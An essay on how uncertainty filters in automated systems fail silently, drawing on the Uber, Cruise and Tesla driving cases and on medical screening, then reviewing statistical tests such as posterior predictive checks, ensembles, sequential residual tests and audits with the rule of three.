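On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the car's data and found that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, the car was then roughly 100 metres away from her. Even within the software's limits on hard braking, it needed only about 40 metres to stop.

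The car failed to stop for Herzberg because its software predicted the wrong path for her. The software predicted an object's path from the object's class and earlier positions. For example, it would normally predict that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions. Suppose a person 6 metres from the car's lane walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. Two positions a second apart are enough to predict that the person will reach the lane in four seconds. The latest position alone doesn't show that the person is moving. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

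Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report, which is slightly less damning, the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it had continually classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. Pedestrians were not especially rare there. The city later counted 66 in a day along about 500 feet of the road, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number.

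The system classified one object as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist within a few seconds, a warning that it had not reliably identified the object. A rule that counted these changes could have slowed the car early. Comparing each predicted position with the next observed one, as Cao and Bansal's robot filter does, could have done the same. Uber's software instead restarted its path prediction each time the class changed.

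The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB's timeline gives the speed, class, predicted path and actions, but no confidence scores. Calling this a silent failure is therefore an inference, though I think a fairly safe one for the first four seconds.

The last seconds involved different problems. The table combines the NTSB's times with the time of the alarm from Streetsblog SF (2019).

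| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 s | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The alarm sounds |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber deliberately included the one-second delay between the software's decision and the alarm because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Whenever the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alarm and slowed down gradually.

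The car could have stopped in time if not for the wrong path prediction, but with 1.2 seconds left, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. A rough calculation from the car's speed and Uber's braking limits suggests that braking at once would still have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 30 mph, so the delay made the crash worse.

Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, and had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The remaining operator was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

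After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. It also made the Volvo's safety systems available again during tests. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This suggests the main fault was in the model, since four seconds is far longer than the delay. But the estimate is Uber's own, and the company changed several things at once.

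### Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco

The car in Tempe took no emergency action in time, but a driverless taxi in San Francisco injured a pedestrian through an action meant to make things safer. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her as it tried to pull over.

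Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact. The taxi then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, which led it to pull over.

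According to Cruise's recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, the company's software either kept the car in place after a collision or moved it out of the traffic lane, depending on who was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Cruise acknowledged in the filing that the software could choose the wrong response after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

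Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions, because a stationary car in traffic is also a hazard. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two deadly US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live lanes. But the right response to one kind of collision can be the worst response to another, so the system needs to identify which kind has occurred.

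The taxi had evidence that should have lowered its confidence in its classification. It had tracked a pedestrian just before the collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the taxi's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. Exponent found no problem with the sensors. Besides misjudging whether moving was safe, the software misjudged how far the taxi needed to move, because it did not recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the curb. The taxi drove about 20 feet at 7.7 mph.

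Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a while. Under the rule for setting thresholds, the taxi should then have moved only if the probability that someone was underneath it was below 0.01%. It's hard to see how a reasonable model could give such a low probability right after a collision near a pedestrian whom the taxi could no longer locate.

The classification alone doesn't show whether this was a silent failure. If the software was confident that it had been in a side impact, its uncertainty estimate was wrong, but if it was unsure and pulled over anyway, the fault was in the rule for acting on uncertainty.

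Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. Krisher (2023) reports that the updated software makes them remain stationary in similar cases. This rule is more cautious, but it works only if the software detects such a case, which it failed to do the first time.

### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

Uber's software had to infer danger from an object's behaviour, whereas Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has a component for detecting poor visibility. FSD steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone to observe the road. Tesla added the component, a "degradation detection system", when it began to phase out radar in 2021. It is meant to alert the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras, which makes it an uncertainty-triggered filter with the driver as the fallback.

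The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating this detector in October 2024. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and, according to Transport Topics, could give the agency grounds to seek a recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the detector either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

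These findings are the closest any of the three cases comes to direct evidence of silent failure, but they don't distinguish between two problems. If the detector's score never rose, the failure was silent. If it rose too late, or rose early but stayed below the threshold, a different threshold might have helped. An alert one second before a crash at 65 mph leaves the driver 29 metres, less than the car needs to stop even if the driver brakes instantly.

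Tesla started developing an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original and updated detectors, and the agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

Tesla also tried to improve its cameras' images. On an April 2025 earnings call, cited in the NHTSA document that closed the first stage of the investigation, the company said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare. If this works, the detector is needed less often, but it is no better at recognising the conditions that remain, such as dust.

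The agency's next letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks for most of the information needed to tell these explanations apart:

- which visibility conditions the system can't recognise at all, which would point to a wrong model
- the confidence threshold that triggers each alert
- how often the detector was right and wrong, counting both missed conditions and false alarms
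- what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms, and whether the detector then missed more real problems

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A detector can measure uncertainty correctly and still fail to protect anyone if the driver doesn't notice the alert. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

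The investigation was still open in August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to complete eight of its answers, including those about the alert threshold and the changes to reduce false alarms. The investigation is an engineering analysis, so the agency's statements are concerns based on the crashes it has reviewed so far, not a finding that a vehicle is defective.

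### Medical filters after a change of hospital

A crash usually prompts an investigation, but when screening software misses an early cancer, nobody may connect a later diagnosis to the software. Evidence about medical filters therefore has to come from following up the cases that the software decided without human review.

The Dutch mammogram study had such outcomes, but it drew both the exams for setting its thresholds and those for testing them from the same screening data. Its results don't show how many cancers the software would miss among the exams it reads alone at a hospital with a different scanner.

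*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports weaker filtering under distribution shift. This gives reason to expect more misses when deployed systems encounter such shift, but the rate of those misses can't be determined from a benchmark.

An increase in missed cancers could be hard to see in a hospital's own records. Suppose the software misses five cancers per 10,000 exams it reads alone at the original site, and eight per 10,000 at a new site. It might still refer the same share of exams to radiologists, so the increase would not show in their workload. Even a hospital that followed every patient would struggle to interpret eight misses in 10,000 exams, because a site with the original rate would record eight or more about 13% of the time by chance.

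### Missing scores and missing successes

Nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a failure rate for Tesla's detector, because nobody outside the company knows how often it worked. If it missed poor visibility in nine crashes and gave timely warnings that prevented ten others, it missed 47% of the dangerous cases. If its warnings prevented 10,000 crashes, it missed 0.09%. NHTSA has asked for the detector's error counts and monthly mileage in each driving mode. These would help, but mileage in clear weather is little evidence of how well the detector works in fog.

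The count of failures is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) is examining why Tesla submitted some crash reports late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection that it says it has fixed. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to go unreported.

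Companies also control much of what outsiders learn about the cause of an accident. Tesla redacted the reasons its cars had stopped in the two fatal crashes that Popa describes. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because, by the department's account, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise hired both outside reviewers. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm that examined Cruise's dealings with regulators had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. This doesn't make Exponent's technical findings wrong, and they are unflattering to Cruise.

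Investigators know that the pedestrian in Tempe died, so in hindsight the software's changing classifications of her look like an obvious reason to brake. The same software may have reclassified bushes, parked cars and plastic bags many times a day when there was no danger, and a rule to brake every time might have caused rear-end collisions. The Tempe data cover a single trip, so they can't show how many needless stops such a rule would have caused.

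## Tests that reveal a wrong uncertainty estimate, and what they miss

Designers can look for a wrong uncertainty estimate before it causes an accident, but the model's own predictions don't contain enough information to find it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) splits a measure of risk into the average entropy of the predictions, the disagreement between trained models, and the distance between the model and reality. Entropy and disagreement can be computed from the predictions alone, but measuring the distance requires information about reality. Tests for a wrong estimate therefore differ mainly in how much of that information they provide. The easiest tests reuse the training data, and the most demanding run the system in new conditions.

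### Checks that need only the model and its data

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data generated by the fitted model. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a new dataset at the same inputs and calculates a statistic from it, then repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the same statistic for the real data lies far outside the simulated range, the model or its prior is probably wrong.

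The result depends heavily on the statistic. When the earlier straight line is fitted to y = x² with 100 training points, the outcomes have a standard deviation of about 0.31 in both the real and the simulated data, because the noise estimate includes the misfit. The model therefore passes a check on the overall spread. A better statistic is the average outcome near the edges (x below −0.8 or above 0.8) minus the average near the middle (x between −0.2 and 0.2). The real difference is about 0.80, while the simulated differences centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The model clearly fails this check, but an analyst would have to suspect a curve to think of it.

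The check is also too lenient because it uses the same data to fit and test the model. For example, a model that estimates an average almost always passes a check on that average, because its posterior already centres on the observed value. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists the known remedies. An analyst can repeat the whole procedure on simulated datasets to learn what a normal result looks like, remove the tested statistic's information from the posterior, or check against held-out data.

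Liu and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require guessing how the model is wrong. The analyst fits the ordinary posterior and the predictively oriented one, which stays spread out when a mixture of parameter values predicts better than any single value, and measures the average distance between their predictions. Some distance is normal in a finite dataset, so the analyst simulates many datasets from the fitted model, fits both posteriors to each, and records the distances. If the observed distance exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, the test rejects the model.

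In simulations with three kinds of regression, the real distance lay far outside the simulated range when the model was wrong. More data made the test more sensitive, but estimating many parameters made errors harder to detect, which is a serious weakness for filters because their models usually have many parameters. Liu and colleagues prove the correct false-alarm rate only for models linear in their parameters, and only under conditions they leave for future work to establish.

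Refitting both posteriors hundreds of times can also take too much computation. In a simulated seismic survey, Liu and colleagues estimated wave speeds in 441 cells from 256 travel times, so they skipped the formal test and compared maps of the two posteriors by eye, which took only twice the computation of the ordinary analysis. The maps looked almost identical when the model was right and clearly different when it assumed the wrong sensor positions.

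The comparison can't reveal errors that mixing parameter values can't correct. Suppose a model assumes a noise standard deviation of 2 when the real one is 1. Mixing can only widen the predictions, so both posteriors settle on the same value. A filter based on this model would be too cautious. If the model instead assumed too little noise, mixing would improve the fit and the comparison could detect the error.

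### Ensembles as detectors of a wrong simulator

An ensemble can also test the model. In simulation-based inference, scientists simulate data for many parameter values and train a neural network to turn a dataset into a posterior. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, train several such networks and measure how much their posteriors differ on simulated data and on real data. If the networks disagree much more on the real data, the simulator may be wrong.

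Alvey and colleagues compared the estimates of five trained networks on sets of ten measurements. The simulator assumed that they all measured the same constant, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. On data that fit these assumptions, the estimates differed by at most about 0.37 posterior standard deviations. The researchers then added a bump, which the simulator couldn't produce, to the middle measurements. Disagreement between the networks began to rise clearly once the bump was about 1.3 times the noise, and kept growing with the bump.

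That is a good result for a signal that can be computed without knowing the true constant. But smaller bumps left disagreement between the networks at its normal level, and a chi-squared test, which compares the squared residuals with the expected noise, was about as sensitive. Alvey and colleagues recommend the chi-squared test as a first check because it takes less computation. They also warn that all the networks can give the same wrong answer.

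A faulty instrument could produce this agreement. Suppose it adds 0.05 to all ten measurements. The data still look like a constant plus ordinary noise, so the offset doesn't make the networks disagree or the chi-squared test fail. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.003, so the estimate is wrong by about 16 standard deviations. Only a comparison with another instrument or a known reference would reveal the error.

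### Two processes that look the same

The tests miss the faulty instrument because its data match what a correct model would produce. A test can also fail because it uses only part of the data. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) demonstrates this by simulating the reliability of a system with three components, such as three AI agents that must all succeed at a task. Each component succeeds 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time.

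A standard statistical model explains these rates by a hidden factor that affects all three components. Under this model, all three succeed on 39.2% of tasks. A different process produces exactly the same rates for single components and pairs, but with all three succeeding on only 33.0% of tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated data from both processes, fitted the standard model, and calculated a lower limit on the system's reliability that should be valid 95% of the time. The table shows how often it was valid in 200 repetitions.

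| Tasks per dataset | Coverage when the model is right | Coverage when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

More data made the wrong limit worse because the model overestimates reliability by 6.2 percentage points at any sample size, while the safety margin for sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. With little data, the margin is sometimes wide enough to hide the overestimate.

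A diagnostic that uses only the single and pair rates gets the same numbers from both processes, apart from sampling noise, so it has no basis for accepting the model in one case and rejecting it in the other. A better formula or a larger sample can't help, because the single and pair rates don't determine how often all three succeed together.

An engineer with the complete records could quickly tell the two processes apart, because exactly one component succeeds on 18.5% of tasks under the standard model and on none under the other process. The danger is greatest when an engineer has tested components only separately or in pairs and has never run the whole system.

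If only those rates are available, the engineer can still calculate the worst case they allow. The first component succeeds on 60% of tasks. It succeeds together with the second on 46.5% and together with the third on 46.5%. These two groups add up to 93% but both fall within the same 60%, so they must overlap by at least 33%, which means all three components succeed together on at least 33% of tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this principle to calculate a lower limit, with an allowance for sampling error. The limit was valid in all 1,600 simulated datasets, but it understated reliability when the standard model was right.

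No diagnostic can confirm that a model is right, even with complete records, so Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend using several tests, each of which can catch errors that the others miss.

### Outcomes held back from training

An analyst can measure coverage on held-out outcomes, but for the straight line, average coverage hid the problem at the edges. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues suggest splitting the data along physically meaningful boundaries, such as those between energies or experiments, to see whether the model works in a regime it wasn't fitted to.

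Suppose the analyst fits the line only to inputs between −1 and 0.5 and holds back everything above 0.5. The 95% intervals then contain about 96% of outcomes for random held-out cases from the fitted range, but only about 6% for cases above 0.5. This test requires no new data and no theory about the curve, but the analyst has to think of withholding one end of the range.

Fitting a model on some regimes in the data and testing it on another can reveal poor extrapolation between them. A hospital, for example, might fit on images from three scanners and test on images from a fourth. This kind of split can't show how a driving model will behave on icy roads if all the recordings come from dry ones.

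A more general method is to train a classifier to distinguish the held-out data from data the model simulates. If the classifier beats chance on new examples, the model is detectably wrong. But the classifier may rely on a tiny difference that doesn't matter for the decision, and its accuracy doesn't measure how wrong the model is. A badly trained classifier can also miss a large difference.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests that each reject a correct model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one rejection is 64%. Even a real alarm may not show which part is faulty. For example, the standard cosmological model, fitted to light from the early universe, predicts that the universe is now expanding more slowly than direct measurements indicate. According to Cruz-Martinez and colleagues, physicists still debate whether the cause is new physics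 or an uncontrolled measurement error.

### Outcomes that arrive during use

Once a system is operating, each new outcome gives a residual, the difference between the outcome and the model's prediction. A common check compares the overall size of the residuals with the expected noise. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) shows that this check misses small errors that follow a pattern, and proposes a test for such patterns that runs as the data arrive.

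The test starts with a list of 156 possible patterns, made from 13 smooth shapes at various sizes and with either sign. Each pattern k predicts an average residual μₖ at every location and starts with a score of 1. After a residual r, the test multiplies that score by

exp[(2rμₖ − μₖ²) / (2σ²)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If a pattern predicts 0.5σ and the residual is σ, its score rises by a factor of 1.45. If the residual is −σ, the score falls to 0.54 times its previous value. The test raises an alarm when the average of all 156 scores reaches 20.

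If the model is right, each factor averages 1, so the average score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's theorem, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the engineer checks. If the model is wrong and one pattern matches the error, that pattern's score grows exponentially. For an error of 0.5σ, that score alone would push the average to 20 after about 64 observations. The same error would raise the overall size of the residuals by only 12%.

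In one simulation, a model used 501 noisy measurements to estimate how a material's diffusivity varies along a line. Kazlauskaite made the model wrong by blending another shape into the true diffusivity. One such shape was a local bump, and another was a straight line that the model's exponential curve could closely match. The table compares detection rates with those of two checks that use only the size of the residuals.

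| Blended shape and its weight | Pattern test | Repeated chi-squared test | Check on overall size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bump, 0.05 | 100% | 52% | 0% |
| Straight line, 0.2 | 58% | 12% | 0% |
| Straight line, 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| Straight line, 1.0 | 100% | 87% | 0% |

The chi-squared rule in the table did worse than the pattern test despite the advantage of a higher false alarm rate, 8.5% of runs with a correct model compared with 0.5%. Neither alternative in the table is the strongest available. For a bump with twice the weight and for the straight line at full weight, a properly calibrated chi-squared test on all 501 measurements also detected every case. The pattern test typically needed only 23 and 44.5 measurements, respectively. Its main benefit in these cases was speed, which matters for a system that acts while the data arrive.

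The smooth error shows why a mistake that can be imitated is dangerous. Even at full weight, its effect on the measurements averaged only 0.57σ, so the model passed the check on overall size every time. But the model's prediction near one end of the line was wrong by 15.3%. In a simulated ice stream, a model that usually passed the same check overestimated the flow of ice at the end of the stream by 36%.

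The pattern test misses errors that resemble none of its patterns. It also needs the right noise level, σ. When Kazlauskaite set σ to 80% of its true value, the false-alarm rate rose to 23.5%, and at half the true value it reached 94.5%. Setting σ too high is safer but slows detection. At twice the true value, the test still detected the straight line at full weight in every run, but typically needed 247.5 measurements instead of 49.

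The 5% limit on false alarms assumes that the monitored data were not used to fit the model. For a filter, the more basic requirement is prompt feedback, which is available in Cao and Bansal's monitoring of prediction errors but not in cancer screening. The test also covers only places where the system has operated, so ten thousand good predictions between −1 and 1 would not reveal the straight line's error at x = 2.

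### Deliberate probes

A single measurement at x = 2 would expose that error, because it would land more than eleven standard deviations from the prediction. A deliberate probe is the most informative test of extrapolation, but it can be dangerous or impossible. An engineer can drive a test car onto an artificial ice patch, but a doctor can't give patients a new infection to test whether the software flags it.

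A simulator can replace some of these probes. In what physicists call a closure test, the analyst generates data from a known truth, runs the whole analysis on them, and checks whether it recovers that truth. This can find programming errors and unstable fitting methods, but not a wrong assumption that the simulator shares with the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues made a related mistake in an earlier version of their paper. They tried to demonstrate the collapse in coverage with data generated from the same model they were fitting, and when they reran that design, coverage was normal.

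Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore suggest generating data under several different theories and measuring which differences the model absorbs while still appearing to fit the data. For a braking system, an engineer could simulate lower and lower friction and record both the error in the predicted stopping distance and the uncertainty score. If the error grows to 10 metres before the score changes, the engineer has found a silent failure and roughly the friction level at which it begins.

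The choice of test also matters when a surprising result has two possible explanations. *NEURONDISCOVER* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a tracer spreads through fluid in the brain. If the tracer clears too slowly, exchange with neighbouring tissue may have changed, or the computer model may be wrong. Measurements at one place may fit both explanations, so the system looks for an intervention and a measurement on which they differ. It also subtracts an allowance for model error before accepting a proposed intervention. This reduced failures among accepted proposals from 15% to 9%, with 60% of proposals accepted. The allowance is itself an estimate, so accepted proposals can still fail.

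A probe reveals a failure only if it lands in the region where the system fails. If that region makes up 1% of the possible conditions, 100 random probes have a 37% chance of missing it. Choosing probes where the model's uncertainty estimate is high doesn't help find silent failures, because the estimate is low there.

### An audit of the cases a filter let through

The most direct test of a filter is to count harmful errors among the cases it passed. Suppose a hospital wants software to clear chest X-rays without a radiologist whenever its uncertainty is below a threshold. During a trial, radiologists still read every X-ray. The software would have cleared 6,000 of 10,000, and the hospital audits a sample of those 6,000. The software would have sent the other 4,000 to radiologists, so they can't contain silent failures.

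The hospital first fixes the software version and the threshold, and defines a harmful error, such as a missed disease that needed treatment within a month. It then draws 300 cleared X-rays at random, one per patient. Specialists who don't know the software's result review each case, using later scans and medical records where possible. The audit doesn't use the uncertainty score after the sample is drawn, so it works even if the score is meaningless.

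Suppose the reviewers find no harmful errors. If the true error rate among cleared cases is p, the probability of finding none in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The limit is therefore about 1%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit for n cases without an error is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hospital that can tolerate only one harmful error in 1,000 cleared cases needs about 3,000 cases without an error, or about 30,000 if it can tolerate only one in 10,000.

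| Harmful errors in 300 cleared cases | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |

The 1% limit applies to the cleared cases. Since the software cleared 60% of all X-rays, silent failures would affect at most about 0.6% of everyone examined.

Independence matters as much as the number of cases. If a car company audits 300 camera images from only ten drives, and all the images from a drive tend to be right or wrong together, the audit has closer to ten independent cases than 300. With no errors in ten cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 26%. Reporting only the best result also breaks the calculation. If a company audits ten filters that each have a true error rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show no errors in 300 cases. The company needs a fresh sample to test the filter it picks.

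The audit can also undercount harm. If the reviewers can't see a tumour that the software missed, they record a success, and only later medical records can correct this.

Even a perfect audit covers only the conditions it sampled. Suppose 1% of the cleared X-rays come from a portable scanner, and the software misses serious disease in 20% of these but makes no harmful errors on the rest. The overall error rate is 0.2%, and the audit has a 55% chance of finding no errors. If the hospital later buys more portable scanners and they supply 30% of the cleared X-rays, the error rate rises to 6%, six times the audited limit. Auditing portable scans separately would probably have revealed the problem, but the hospital would have needed a reason to do so.

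Bhardwaj and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of a certificate, which applies only to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the system design that produced the data. The hospital would also need a new audit if it updated the software or raised the threshold. With a higher threshold, the software would handle some X-rays that it previously referred to radiologists, and none of those could have been among the 300.
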